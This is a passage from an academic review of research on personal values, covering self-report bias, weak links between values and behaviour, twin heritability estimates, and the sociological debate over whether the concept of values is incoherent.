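Self-reports inflate the link between values and behaviour, just as they inflate the link between values and traits. Suppose a fifth of the variation in each score comes from a general wish to appear kind, and the remaining parts of the two scores correlate at .25. The observed correlation will then be .8 × .25 + .2, or .40. Memory may add to the error, since people who value helpfulness may more easily recall the times they helped.

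Ratings by other people remove much of this, though partners make errors of their own. They see only some of what a person does, and a wife who knows that her husband thinks of himself as generous may credit him with generosity she has rarely seen. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) had 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States report their values and rate their own behaviour and a partner's. In both sets of ratings, the statistical model supported a distinction between nineteen kinds of behaviour, one for each value, so the finer divisions of the circle are not limited to self-reports.

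Researchers can also ask about behaviour as it happens. In their second study, Skimina and colleagues contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week, asking what they had been doing in the past fifteen minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them at the time. The 9,416 reports showed meaningful links between activities and values. But the reports measured what the researchers call *value states*, the importance of a value at that moment, rather than *value traits*, its importance to the person in general. If a man says that benevolence mattered to him while he was bathing his daughter, we learn how he understands what he was doing, but not whether a questionnaire could have predicted it.

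Fewer studies observe behaviour directly. In a 2011 study by Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz, people who cared more about others' welfare than about power were more likely to cooperate in a game about sharing money. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that link children's values to their behaviour in experiments and to what their classmates said about them. Such studies are the best evidence against the suspicion that values exist only in questionnaire answers, although each covers a narrow range of behaviour.

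### Why the links are weak

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that pressure to follow norms partly hides the effect of values. Nearly everyone visits a sick friend, including people who care little about benevolence, so the visit reveals little about anyone's values. This would be one explanation for why benevolence and conformity had only marginal links with behaviour. If it is right, a value's link with an act should be weakest where people expect the act of everyone, and should grow when nobody is watching. It would be evidence against the explanation if private acts were just as loosely tied to values as public ones.

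The Polish results fit it imperfectly. Churchgoing correlated .33 with tradition, even though 89 per cent of respondents believed in God, which might suggest strong pressure to go to church. However, the study did not measure this pressure, which may have been weak in the large cities where many respondents lived.

Another explanation is that values conflict. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of churchgoing, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. In *Value Priorities and Behavior*, Schwartz therefore criticises research that looks for the effects of single values, and he proposes relating behaviour to the whole system of priorities. On this view, an act should correlate positively with values on one side of the circle and negatively with those opposite, and both sets together should predict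 it better than the first alone.

The correlations fit this pattern. Praying correlated .34 with tradition and −.22 with hedonism, while getting drunk correlated .26 with hedonism and −.19 with following rules. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks, because centring the scores makes opposing values correlate more negatively. If tradition and hedonism were unrelated, their combined correlation with praying would be .40. If they correlated at −.40, it would be only .35, barely above the .34 for tradition alone. Evidence of a trade-off therefore depends on how much the opposing value improves the prediction, not on whether it correlates negatively with the behaviour.

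Conflict between values can also completely hide a link between a value and behaviour. Lönnqvist and colleagues call an act *value-ambivalent* if some people do it for the sake of one value and others for the sake of an opposing one. For example, half of all donors might give to charity out of concern for others and half to improve their standing. Benevolence might then correlate .30 with giving in the first group and −.30 in the second, and the two correlations would cancel out. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people in advance what a donation would mean to them and grouping them by their answers. If the correlation were still zero within each group, the explanation would be wrong.

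The links may also be weak because the measures do not match. A value is meant to apply across situations, while a single act depends on opportunity, money, health and the weather. If so, adding up many acts should strengthen the links, because these other influences cancel out. If ten acts each correlate .15 with a value and .15 with one another, their total correlates .31 with the value. Skimina and colleagues found an increase of this kind, but situational pressure could also explain it, since pressures that differ from act to act would cancel out too. A better test is to make the value question as specific as the act. If mismatch is the problem, asking how much honesty matters in business should predict Ana's dealings with suppliers better than asking about honesty in general. Under strong pressure to be honest with suppliers, neither question would predict her dealings with them.

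### What people count as an instance of a value

Part of the mismatch between values and behaviour may arise because researchers choose which acts to count. One man may think of being helpful as giving directions to strangers, while another thinks of it as mending his neighbour's fence. If a questionnaire covers only help given to strangers, the second man will appear not to live by his values.

For *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel and colleagues asked 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for concrete examples of various values. The examples differed between countries in several respects and varied widely within each country. In a second study, 677 students successfully matched examples to values, even when only people from another country had offered those examples. The students therefore seem to have shared an understanding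 of the abstract values but differed in which acts came to mind first.

This makes the problem less serious than the one Gibbins and Walker found, where people appeared to understand the words themselves differently. It still matters for prediction, because someone who never thinks of recycling as a way to protect nature won't recycle for that reason, even if he would see the connection at once when someone pointed it out.

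Researchers could ask each person which acts express a value and then count only those acts. If differing examples weaken the links, this should strengthen them. But people would have to name the acts beforehand. Otherwise, they could call whatever they had done an expression of their values, and the link would be secure whatever they did. (Inferring values from behaviour in order to explain that behaviour invites a similar charge of circularity.)

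A single correlation may also hide differences between people who care about a value and people who do not. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, cite their earlier finding that tradition correlated .63 with traditional behaviour a year later at the 90th percentile of importance, but only .22 at the 10th. These are *quantile correlations*, which estimate how closely two scores are related around a given point in their distributions. The finding makes sense if people act on the values that matter most to them and otherwise respond to circumstances. However, the weaker correlation could also arise because people who care little about tradition rarely behave traditionally, which leaves little variation to predict.

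### Stability in adults

Lake and colleagues reasoned that if people act most consistently on their important values, those values should be the most stable, because acting on a value may strengthen it. They measured twenty values in 2,875 Australian adults in 2017 and 2019, using best-worst choices. For comparison, they measured fifteen narrow personality traits in 2,424 of the same people. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be. Traits were about equally stable at all levels, though often slightly less stable at the extremes.

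This would be a new kind of evidence that values differ from traits, but the scoring may have contributed to the result. Value scores depended on the ratio of "most important" to "least important" choices and ran from 0.25 to 4, with 1 as the neutral point, so the upper half of the scale was four times as long as the lower half. Stretching the top of a scale can by itself raise quantile correlations there, and the traits had an evenly spaced five-point scale. Taking logarithms of the value scores would make the two halves equal, and repeating the analysis with them would show how much of the difference remains. The sample was also selective, because fewer than two in five of the 7,453 people who answered the first values survey were still taking part after two years, and those who stayed were older and cared more about security and rules.

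Psychologists distinguish two kinds of stability. *Rank-order stability* means that people keep their positions relative to one another, so that someone who cares more about power than most people do still does two years later. *Profile stability* means that one person's values stay in much the same order of importance. A population could have rank-order stability without profile stability. If everyone came to care far more about security after a war, each person's order would change, but the people who had always cared most about security could still be ahead of the rest.

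According to Daniel and colleagues' summary of earlier research, adults' values are highly stable and change mostly after major events such as emigration. But people might give the same answers over time only because they hold on to a fixed picture of themselves. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* tested this by having other people describe the participants' values twice, three years apart. These descriptions were no less stable than self-ratings of values or other people's ratings of traits, both in how participants ranked relative to one another and in the pattern of values within each person. A fixed self-image cannot explain the stability of other people's descriptions, although acquaintances may also hold on to a fixed picture of someone.

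When people come to care more about one value, they tend to care less about the values opposite it on the circle. Immigrants who come to care more about self-direction, for example, usually come to care less about conformity. This agrees with the experiments in which researchers deliberately raised one value and its opposite fell.

Other panel results give less support to the idea that values are distinct from traits. Lake and colleagues cite studies in which traits predicted later values more strongly than values predicted later traits. This pattern would be expected if values are surface expressions of basic traits, as the personality psychologists McCrae and Costa believe. It could also arise if the trait questionnaires were more reliable than the values questionnaires, since more reliable measures generally predict better.

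### Children whose values do not fit the circle

Children's values change more than adults' do. Daniel and colleagues asked whether they change most in children whose values fit together badly. They combined 13 samples from seven cultures, with 7,126 children and adolescents who had each reported their values at least twice. The samples' average ages ranged from 6 to 14.

The researchers scored coherence with unfolding, the method that places people and values on the same map. If power is next to achievement on the map, a girl who values achievement highly but doesn't care about power has no good place on it, because any point near one value is also near the other. Her misfit score is the distance between her actual ratings and the ratings implied by her best position. Each child received two scores, one from a map fitted to the child's own sample and one from Schwartz's theoretical circle.

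The researchers measured change in two ways: how far the value that changed most had moved, and how much the changes varied across a child's ten values. Children with higher misfit scores changed more. Across the samples and measures, 80 of the 88 correlations between misfit and change were positive and significant. The average correlations ranged from .29 to .40 for misfit with the sample's own map, and from .15 to .20 for misfit with the theoretical circle. The pattern was similar at all ages.

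Daniel and colleagues suggest that children may find incoherence uncomfortable, that competing goals may be hard to pursue together, or that children gradually adopt the more coherent values of their group. They acknowledge that their data do not show which of these explanations, if any, is correct.

Carelessness could produce the same result. A child who marks answers almost at random will have a jumbled profile in the first year and a different jumbled profile in the second, so he will appear to have changed. Misfit was more closely related to the simple difference between two occasions (up to .40) than to trends estimated from three or more (at most .29), which fits this explanation because random errors affect simple differences more. Testing the children again after a week would help, because random answers should change in that time while real conflicts remain.

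This research also uses "coherent" in a narrow sense, so a girl who wants to be top of the class and also to look after her friends may know exactly what she wants and still fit the circle poorly. The circle was not a demanding standard either. Among Palestinian adolescents in Israel, its Stress was .27, against .28 for randomly shuffled answers and .20 for the map fitted to their own answers. The higher correlations for the samples' own maps may therefore mean that children change when they differ from their peers, whether or not their values are coherent. The researchers did not preregister the study, and at most 4,519 children had the complete data needed for these correlations.

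### What twin studies assume

Twin studies ask why people differ in their values. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, greater resemblance between identical twins points to genetic influence. *Heritability* is the share of the differences among people in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. The simplest estimates use the correlation between identical twins (r₁) and between fraternal twins (r₂):

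Heritability = 2(r₁ − r₂)

Shared environment = 2r₂ − r₁

Everything else = 1 − r₁

Shared environment covers everything other than genes that makes children raised together alike. "Everything else" covers experiences that only one twin has, and measurement error. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations for the trait of self-directedness of .52 in identical twins and .36 in fraternal twins. The formulas give .32 for heritability, .20 for shared environment and .48 for everything else, close to the .29, .22 and .49 that the researchers obtained from a fuller model.

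The formulas can also fail. For persistence, the correlation was .56 for identical twins and .11 for fraternal twins. The formulas would give a heritability of .90, which is higher than the identical twins' correlation. This suggests that the effects of genes do not simply add up, or that some other assumption is wrong. The fuller model put the heritability of persistence at .52.

The assumption of equal surroundings is doubtful for values in particular. Identical twins may spend more time together and talk more about politics or religion, and if this raises their correlation by .05, it raises the estimated heritability by .10. The method also assumes that parents do not choose partners with similar genes for the trait being studied. If they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas underestimate heritability. People often marry someone with similar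 political and religious views, and some early twin studies of conservatism included data on spouses partly for this reason. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that culture passed from parents to children can look just like genetic inheritance, and that separating the two may require data on adopted or fostered children.

### Are values as heritable as traits?

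*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. The samples included children as well as adults. Knafo and Spinath studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 (*Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*), and Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam studied 174 pairs of seven-year-olds in Israel (*Values in Middle Childhood*). Researchers who studied 399 pairs of young twins and their biological parents attributed the resemblance between parents and children mainly to shared genes. Most of the differences in values, however, came from influences that members of a family do not share.

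Lake and colleagues describe values and traits as similarly heritable. In the Swedish study, heritability estimates for the seven personality scales ranged from .29 to .52. The old proposal that traits are inherited and values are learned therefore doesn't distinguish the two, but similar heritability doesn't make them the same thing.

Heritability cannot show whether values are a separate construct, because almost everything that psychologists measure is heritable to some degree. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of emerging adults, reports significant heritability for every measure, with an average of 34 per cent. The estimate for media use, which nobody considers a basic part of the mind, was 51 per cent, close to the 53 per cent for environmental concerns.

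A more useful question is whether the same genes influence values and traits. Researchers test this by correlating one twin's value score with the other twin's trait score. If the correlation is higher in identical than in fraternal pairs, the value and the trait share some genetic influences. Twin studies have found such overlap. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, looked for it in DNA, using a score that adds up many small genetic differences associated with neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. The score's correlations with the ten values rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle. This is surprising, because Parks-Leduc and colleagues found that emotional stability itself was unrelated to any of those values. The result needs to be replicated before researchers can place much confidence in it.

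Complete genetic overlap between values and traits would mean that every gene affecting values also affects traits. Values could still be distinct from traits, because two people with the same inherited temperament might learn to approve of different things. Genes that seemed to affect values but not traits would count against the view that values are only surface expressions of traits, but those genes might just as well be influencing attitudes or how people answer questionnaires.

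## The argument that the concept of values is incoherent

Some sociologists argue that the word "values" covers several unrelated things, or nothing beyond the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If they are right, researchers who correlate value scores with behaviour, or compare them between twins, are wrong to assume that the word refers to something a person has, and better questionnaires would not help.

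### Older complaints

Some researchers have found the concept of values unclear. Hawley (1976), in *Value as a Sociological Concept*, complained that the word could mean goals, objects, conditions, motives, attitudes or criteria of behaviour. Rohan (2000), in *A Rose by Any Name?*, called inconsistent definitions "epidemic" in the field. According to Wuthnow, in *The sociological study of values*, the sociologist Robin Williams wrote in 1958 that a "relatively clear and sophisticated conception" of the place of values had spread through American sociology. But Williams came to doubt that any one definition could cover everything. Williams and Albert list interests, pleasures, duties, wants and aversions among the possible meanings.

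Rohan suggests that researchers may have used "values" to mean four different things: personal value systems, social value systems, worldviews and ideologies. A woman might put excitement first in her own life, belong to a church that puts charity first, believe the world is dangerous, and support a party that promises more police. A researcher who calls all four her values will find that they conflict, although the woman may not be confused about anything.

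Circular explanation is harder to fix than loose terminology. In 1964, Judith Blake and Kingsley Davis objected that sociologists often infer people's values from their behaviour and then use those values to explain the same behaviour. Hawley found an example in a report by Evon Vogt and John Roberts on the five New Mexico communities studied by Kluckhohn's Harvard project. During a severe drought, the Zuni and Navaho held more ceremonies and the Mormons held prayer meetings. The Texans wanted to seed the clouds and asked the Governor for money, while the Spanish-Americans did nothing. Vogt and Roberts concluded that each group had responded according to its distinctive values.

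Hawley could not tell from the report what these values were or how they differed from the rest of each group's culture. If the Texans had prayed and the Mormons had seeded the clouds, the explanation would have worked equally well. He thought sociologists should study behaviour, which anyone can observe, and leave values to the humanities. Steinert (2023), in *Sociology and Value*, describes a similar 1956 proposal by Franz Adler, who wanted sociologists to treat values and actions as identical. This would end the circularity only by making values unable to explain actions.

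In *Culture in Action* (1986), Ann Swidler argued that values explain little, even if people have them. She described culture as a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles from which people put together ways of acting. Suppose two teenagers both want to be lawyers, but only one grew up among people who write formal letters and know which courses to apply for. If only that teenager becomes a lawyer, a difference in values will not explain it, because both wanted the same thing. Swidler made an exception for unsettled times, when a new ideology may give people their goals directly.

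*From Conscious Values to Tacit Beliefs* (2017) recounts Stephen Vaisey's 2009 reply to Swidler. Vaisey argued that she could not explain why people choose one cultural tool over another. He proposed that culture forms largely unconscious dispositions that move people to act, and also supplies the reasons they give afterwards. The paper objects that this leaves too little room for how people interpret a situation.

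### Martin and Lembo's argument

Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, bring many of these complaints together. They accept that people value things, and that an apple can have value. They reject the further claim that we need values, as abstract things in their own right, to explain why someone picks the apple. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Sociologists describe values as shared and legitimate principles about what people should do, and expect these principles to explain what people actually do.
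2. The principles that people profess predict their conduct poorly.
3. Defenders of values have responded either by making values more abstract, which Martin and Lembo call *elevation*, or by placing them deep inside the person as whatever drives conduct, which they call *submergence*.
4. Elevated values explain little, because it is hard to tell what anyone who holds them will do.
5. Submerged values explain conduct only by definition, or else they are a part of personality under another name.
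6. Researchers who use the theory of shared principles but support it with data on how individuals differ are therefore combining two incompatible concepts.

They conclude that sociologists should stop using the concept.

Their main example of the gap between principle and conduct comes from Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist who studied race relations in the United States in the 1940s. White landowners in the South told him how important honesty was to them, and he believed they meant it, but they also bragged about cheating Black people.

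### Values too high to explain conduct

Researchers who give values a central role in explaining behavior expect them to guide people without compelling them, so they are not surprised when the situation or a competing value outweighs a particular value. Martin and Lembo reply that values then resemble proverbs, because one can be found to fit whatever people do. Someone who seizes a chance can cite "he who hesitates is lost", and someone who lets it pass can cite "look before you leap".

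This comparison is fair if researchers choose the relevant value after seeing what someone did, but less fair if they record people's priorities beforehand. Suppose one man ranks loyalty above honesty and another does the reverse. The theory predicts that the first is more likely to cover up for a friend, and it would be wrong if the second did so just as often.

Rokeach suggested that people keep conflicting parts of their belief systems in separate compartments, so the landowners' honesty might apply to white people but not to Black people. Martin and Lembo reply that the compartments could be much smaller. A landowner might also decide that certain white people don't deserve full honesty. A researcher could then describe his value only by listing the people he was honest with, but the value was supposed to explain whom he was honest with.

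But a researcher could ask the landowner in advance whom he thinks he must be honest with. If he says white merchants, and then deals fairly with a white merchant who has just arrived in the county, his principle, though racist, has predicted his behavior. The example therefore shows that "honesty" is too vague a description of his value, not that he has none.

Martin and Lembo also doubt that people talk much about values except when researchers ask them to. They know of no studies of how people use values to persuade each other in everyday conversation. They add that, as far as they know, no sociologist's list of values has ever included fairness, which may be the most persuasive moral principle among English speakers. That point depends on the exact word "fairness", since Schwartz's list includes equality and social justice.

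Martin and Lembo most criticise the theory of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, which already allowed for some distance between values and actions. Steinert explains that Parsons thought many actions serve immediate ends, and that institutions connect those ends with a society's ultimate values. A coal miner's work may eventually serve railway transport, but many steps separate that end from what he does in the mine. Parsons could therefore accept that values predict single acts badly. However, the longer the chain between an action and a value, the harder it is to say what evidence would count against the theory.

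### Values too deep to be separate from conduct

The sociologist Orlando Patterson distinguishes the values that people espouse from their "experiential" values, which drive their behaviour automatically. On this view, Myrdal's landowners would have espoused honesty but had some other experiential value, such as profit or domination. Martin and Lembo object that Patterson defines experiential values as causes of behaviour, so no behaviour could show that they are unimportant. They point out that if a value is whatever leads something to behave as it tends to, even a rock that rolls downhill has values.

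Other researchers avoid this problem by measuring values with a questionnaire. Martin and Lembo object especially to Schwartz's portraits, which ask people how similar they are to someone else. If a woman says she resembles a person who looks for adventures, and later goes looking for one, the researcher has shown only that she knows what sort of person she is. Martin and Lembo give a similar example from Ethan Fosse's study of young Black Americans. Those who were out of work and education were twice as likely as the others to agree that they liked to take risks. Fosse interpreted this as a difference in values, but it could just as well be a difference in personality.

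This is a good objection to such items, and it fits the finding that the portraits correlate more strongly with some traits than abstract value words do. But whether values are only personality depends on what personality means. If it means the Big Five, the correlations reported earlier are mostly too low to support the claim. Martin and Lembo define personality much more broadly, as any stable potential to respond in certain ways across situations. Values could be part of personality in this sense and still differ from its other parts, just as memory and eyesight are different abilities.

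Martin and Lembo find another inconsistency in the content of the questionnaires. Sociologists often contrast values with self-interest, and *Values Theory and Research* describes values as encouraging people to set aside their own desires to cooperate. Yet Schwartz's list of values includes pleasure and wealth, so a sociologist who uses it to show that morality influences conduct would have to count greed as evidence of that influence.

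Schwartz can avoid this objection because he does not claim that all values are moral. But Martin and Lembo are right that the list mixes different kinds of concern. Most people would mind if a neighbour cared less than they do about honesty, but not about pleasure. Researchers could separate moral values from the others by asking people which values everyone should hold.

### The condition that researchers leave out

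Kluckhohn's definition of a value as a "conception of the desirable" is still popular. Martin and Lembo point out that, taken literally, the definition would apply to a man who craves human flesh, knows that he does, and eats his neighbour. Requiring a value to be widely shared would not help, since a liking for pizza may be as widespread as a belief in equal rights.

Kluckhohn excluded such cases by requiring that the person consider the preference justified. Martin and Lembo searched for sociological articles published since 1990 that cite his phrase, and found none that mentioned this condition. Their reading of the phrase is uncharitable, because Kluckhohn contrasted the desirable with what people merely desire. But the articles' omission matters, because ratings of importance do not show whether people consider their preferences justified.

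With the condition restored, a value is a wish combined with a judgement about that wish. Martin and Lembo think this shows that values come from situations in which people have to justify themselves and refer to values to do so. They draw on the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who argued in 1940 that people often state their motives after they have acted, usually because someone has questioned them, and that they choose motives to suit the listener. A man who leaves a party early may tell his host he has work in the morning and his wife he was bored. An interviewer who hears only one of these reasons can't assume that it caused him to leave.

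Martin and Lembo also think the habit of giving such reasons is fairly modern. The anthropologist Jane Collier studied a Spanish village in the 1960s, when people often explained their actions by shrugging or saying that it was the custom. When she returned in the 1980s, young adults felt they had to explain their actions as conscious choices based on their own principles. Other research shows that middle-class parents spend more time explaining their reasons to their children, and that people with more education are better at justifying their views. Researchers may therefore believe educated people's accounts of themselves too easily and distrust those of poorer people, who have had less practice at explaining themselves.

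This is a reason for caution when interviewers ask people to explain themselves. It applies less directly to ratings, which require no explanation. Maio and Olson's experiments suggest that most people have few arguments ready for the values they rate highly. If values were mainly products of self-justification, people should have had more arguments ready. But the experiments also support Mills, because people seemed to invent reasons when asked.

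### From Lotze to Parsons

Martin and Lembo argue that the concept of values is unstable because of its history. Western philosophers discussed human action for some 2,200 years without referring to "values" as a class of abstract things. In the mid-nineteenth century, the German philosopher Hermann Lotze borrowed the term from economics to connect what is with what ought to be. He distinguished things that exist, such as stones, from ideas that are valid but do not exist in the same way, such as theorems, which have no weight or location. He proposed that values join existence and validity, because a value is something that ought to exist.

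Later German thinkers used the idea to describe different areas of culture, such as science, art and religion. The first version American sociologists adopted was influenced by Georg Simmel. In *The Polish Peasant*, published from 1918, W. I. Thomas and Florian Znaniecki used "value" to mean an object that has meaning for people, who may therefore act towards it. A family's field was a value in this sense, but an unknown rock on the seabed was not. Spranger's types of person came from the same German debates.

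Max Weber thought that values divide people as well as guide them. According to Steinert, Weber distinguished seven spheres of life, including science, politics and religion, each with its own ultimate value. A historian, for example, may have to choose between publishing a document because it is true and suppressing it because it would harm her country. Weber thought she could use reason to work out how to achieve either end, but not to decide which to prefer. He was also uneasy with the word "value". In a note on the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, he suggested replacing "values" with another term, but left a blank where the new term should have gone.

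Parsons introduced Weber's work to many American sociologists, but Martin and Lembo argue that he almost reversed Weber's view of values. Weber saw conflict, but Parsons saw a common set of ultimate values that held society together. He also contrasted values with interests, to show that economists could not explain all human action. His favourite evidence was the professions. A doctor knows more than her patients and could exploit them, but claims to put their welfare first. Parsons took this as proof that people can act from disinterested principle. Martin and Lembo reply that he was too ready to believe what professionals said about themselves.

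By the time Rokeach defined values as beliefs, values had become abstract, and sociologists expected them to be both shared by a society and part of each individual's mind. Martin and Lembo think most sociologists later abandoned the theory that had made sense of Parsons's concept of values but kept the concept.

The history helps explain why sociologists expect so much of values, but it does not show that the present concept is incoherent. Chemists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", even after physicists had split one. The question is whether researchers today still need the whole role Parsons gave values. Rokeach had already dropped part of that role, since he thought people share the same values but rank them differently.

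### Interests as a replacement

Martin and Lembo want to replace values with *interests*. They use the word for a relation of concern between a person and an object, as the person experiences it. They do not mean what would objectively benefit the person, because they think no observer can work that out. They regard *having* an interest, as a shareholder does in a company, and *taking* an interest, as a birdwatcher does in herons, as two forms of the same relation. They find a precedent in Adam Smith, who thought that people are naturally interested in the fortunes of others.

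In their account, an interest has three parts that strengthen one another. It is directed at an object (intention), makes the person notice it (attention), and leads them to treat it partly as an extension of themselves (extension). Suppose a man reluctantly takes over his late father's allotment. He starts to notice the tomatoes, reads about blight, and by August is as upset by a hailstorm as if it had hit him.

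Martin and Lembo support this account with research on ownership and the body. People find objects more attractive and remember them better when they believe the objects are theirs. In laboratory experiments, people can come to feel that a false hand is part of their body. These findings show that the boundaries of the self are flexible, but they are only distant evidence about something like a lifelong concern for the poor.

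Interests also change what counts as a good explanation. In 2010, Vaisey studied the role of values in poverty using teenagers' answers about how far they hoped to go in school. Martin and Lembo doubt that such hopes measure values. School may simply bore a teenager, especially one who does badly at it and sees no benefit in staying. Similarly, low rates of home ownership among Black Americans need not mean that they care more about spending now than about saving. A researcher who interviewed Black Americans about buying a home found some who were wholly committed to the idea but also knew that they might have to buy at a high price and sell at a low one.

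These explanations are better than a vague reference to the values of the poor, but accepting them does not require giving up the concept of values. A person can value owning a home and still decide against buying one because she expects to lose money, and Rokeach's theory allows for this.

### Replies in defence of values

Vaisey (2021), in *Welcome to the Real World*, uses the study of values to illustrate a wider complaint about his own field, the sociology of culture and cognition. He calls it a "virtual world" and argues that its members only pretend to do interdisciplinary work. According to Steinert, Vaisey's main objection to Martin and Lembo is that they attack Parsons's conception of values and miss what researchers now study. Steinert agrees. Martin and Lembo (2022) replied in the same journal with *Response to Vaisey*.

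Vaisey's objection works well against the claim that researchers combine incompatible concepts. Schwartz's theory does not require everybody to share the same priorities or be obliged to follow them, so data on individual differences are the right evidence for it. Researchers make Parsons's claim only if they also use Schwartz's scores to show that common moral principles hold society together.

The objection does not defeat the whole argument. Martin and Lembo (2020) criticise Schwartz's portraits directly. The suspicion that these portraits measure personality does not depend on Parsons, and neither does the question of whether people state their principles before they act or make them up afterwards.

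Hitlin and Piliavin (2004), in *Values: Reviving a Dormant Concept*, identified similar faults in sociology but drew the opposite conclusion. They thought sociologists often had only a superficial understanding of values, and either overstated how much values determine or treated them as too subjective. They believed better concepts and measures would correct this. In Steinert's summary, they separated values from attitudes and traits on much the same grounds as psychologists, and added that norms feel like pressure from outside while values motivate people from within.

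Martin and Lembo are not convinced by such distinctions. They mention Hitlin and Piliavin's view that love is a value but sex is not, because sex only expresses the value of love. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they think a lover values the other person, not love or sex. This is plausible for someone in love, but less so for someone who values love and has not yet found anyone to love.

In *Values as the Core of Personal Identity*, Hitlin (2003) argues that values unify a person's social identities. For example, a woman who is a nurse, a daughter and a trade unionist may see herself as looking after people in all three roles. Martin and Lembo treat this kind of account as submergence, and they cite Hitlin's later description of values as "bright lights" as an example of elevation. But the two ideas are compatible. A nun's devotion to God is about as abstract as a concern can be, and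 it may also be the most important part of who she is.

Miles (2015) defends values as a form of culture that can motivate action. He argues that theories of how culture affects action should also specify which motives matter, and that values help explain why people behave consistently in different situations. If so, sociologists who dropped values could explain how motives work but say little about what motivates people. Martin and Lembo reply that the evidence comes largely from questionnaires in which people recognise themselves. Whether their reply succeeds depends on how the questionnaire and the behaviour are related, not on whether the two are correlated.

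Researchers also agree more about the definition of values than the many complaints suggest. Steinert finds that theories in psychology and sociology now converge on the idea that values are abstract goals not tied to specific situations. This does not answer the charge of circularity, but it weakens the claim that everyone is talking about something different.

### Studying acts of valuation

Heinich (2020), in *A Pragmatic Redefinition of Value(s)*, agrees that surveys of values have serious flaws. She objects that they rarely define the term clearly, and that they assume people know their own principles of judgement as well as they know their opinions and behaviour. But she wants to keep the concept of values and redefine it. Following Dewey, she starts from *valuation*, the acts by which people give something a positive or negative value.

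According to Heinich, people can show what something is worth to them through measurement, attachment or judgement. If a town is deciding whether to demolish a concrete theatre, a developer might offer a price for the land (measurement), a former actor might keep a brick from the stage door (attachment), and a historian might tell the council that the building is rare (judgement). Heinich argues that sociologists should observe all three in the situations where they occur.

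Heinich argues that the theatre's value results from the building's actual features, the categories people use to judge it, and institutions such as a register of protected buildings. The value is therefore neither a fixed property of the building nor an illusion. Values in the plural, such as beauty or rarity, are shared mental representations that people rely on in these judgements. They differ between societies, but that does not make them unreal. Some sociologists infer from unequal schools that the ideal of equality is a myth. Heinich replies that people can share an ideal and fail to achieve it.

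Heinich also rejects the contrast between values and interests, but replaces it with a distinction between public and private values. The developer may privately care most about his profit but publicly talk about new homes for young families. Martin and Lembo would have sociologists study his interest in the land, while Heinich would have them study why he can't use his profit as an argument at the council meeting.

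Her approach provides some of what Martin and Lembo found missing, because she studies how people refer to values when no researcher has given them a list. It is less useful for explaining private conduct. A sociologist who records every speech at the meeting will know which arguments the town accepts, but not whether the historian would have defended the theatre if she had lived next to it. Martin and Lembo grant that research on valuation avoids the problems of values, but do not think it solves them.

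### Does prediction remove the circularity?

Hawley's complaint about the drought does not apply when researchers measure values first and observe different conduct later. If a questionnaire in January predicts who will volunteer in June, the researchers have not inferred the values from the volunteering, and the prediction could have failed. Studies that measure how much people value tradition and then observe their traditional behaviour a year later meet this condition, as do studies that compare people's values with what their classmates or partners say about them.

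But a successful prediction is not always an explanation. A man's churchgoing last year predicts his churchgoing this year very well, but it doesn't tell us why he goes. If a value question is mostly a reworded question about what people usually do, the answers will likewise predict behaviour without explaining it. Measuring values and behaviour at different times does not resolve this part of Martin and Lembo's objection.

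One way to test it is to see whether value scores add anything to a record of past behaviour. Suppose a value correlates .30 with this year's churchgoing and .40 with last year's, and churchgoing in the two years correlates .60. The correlation between the value and this year's churchgoing among people with the same past record is then:

(.30 − .40 × .60) / √((1 − .40²)(1 − .60²)) = .08

Very little of the value's effect is left after controlling for last year's churchgoing. The value may still have been important, because it may also have been the reason for last year's churchgoing. If so, the control removes part of the effect that the researcher wanted to find.

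A better test would use behaviour people have had no chance to show before. Researchers could use a questionnaire to measure how much people value protecting nature, and then record who joins when their town introduces a new scheme for sharing tools. The questionnaire should use abstract words instead of descriptions of what someone does. If it predicted who joined better than people's traits and habits did, it would be hard to argue that the researchers were only describing old behaviour in new words.

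Even this would not explain how the value worked. Saying that a glass broke because it was brittle is informative, since not everything that falls breaks, but a physicist can explain more by describing the bonds in the glass. Similarly, naming a person's value may identify a real tendency, but psychologists would still have to find out which thoughts and feelings produce it.

### Does a mixed record show a confused concept?

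Inconsistent definitions do not by themselves make a concept incoherent. Biologists have used "gene" to mean a unit of inheritance, a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and other things. This causes misunderstandings, but each definition can be clear, and biologists have discovered a great deal using all of them. Each of Rohan's four constructs could likewise be useful under its own name.

Changing the meaning of a word within an argument is a mistake. For example, someone might argue that values hold society together, that surveys show values influence behaviour, and that society therefore depends on what the surveys measure. "Values" means common obligations in the first claim and individual priorities in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Martin and Lembo have good reason to object to such arguments, but a writer can correct the mistake by stating which sense is meant.

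Martin and Lembo compare their proposal with the way physicists came to distinguish momentum from force, which had once shared a name. The comparison seems to favour separating the senses of "value" over abandoning it, because physicists needed both concepts and kept both.

### Do interests avoid the same objections?

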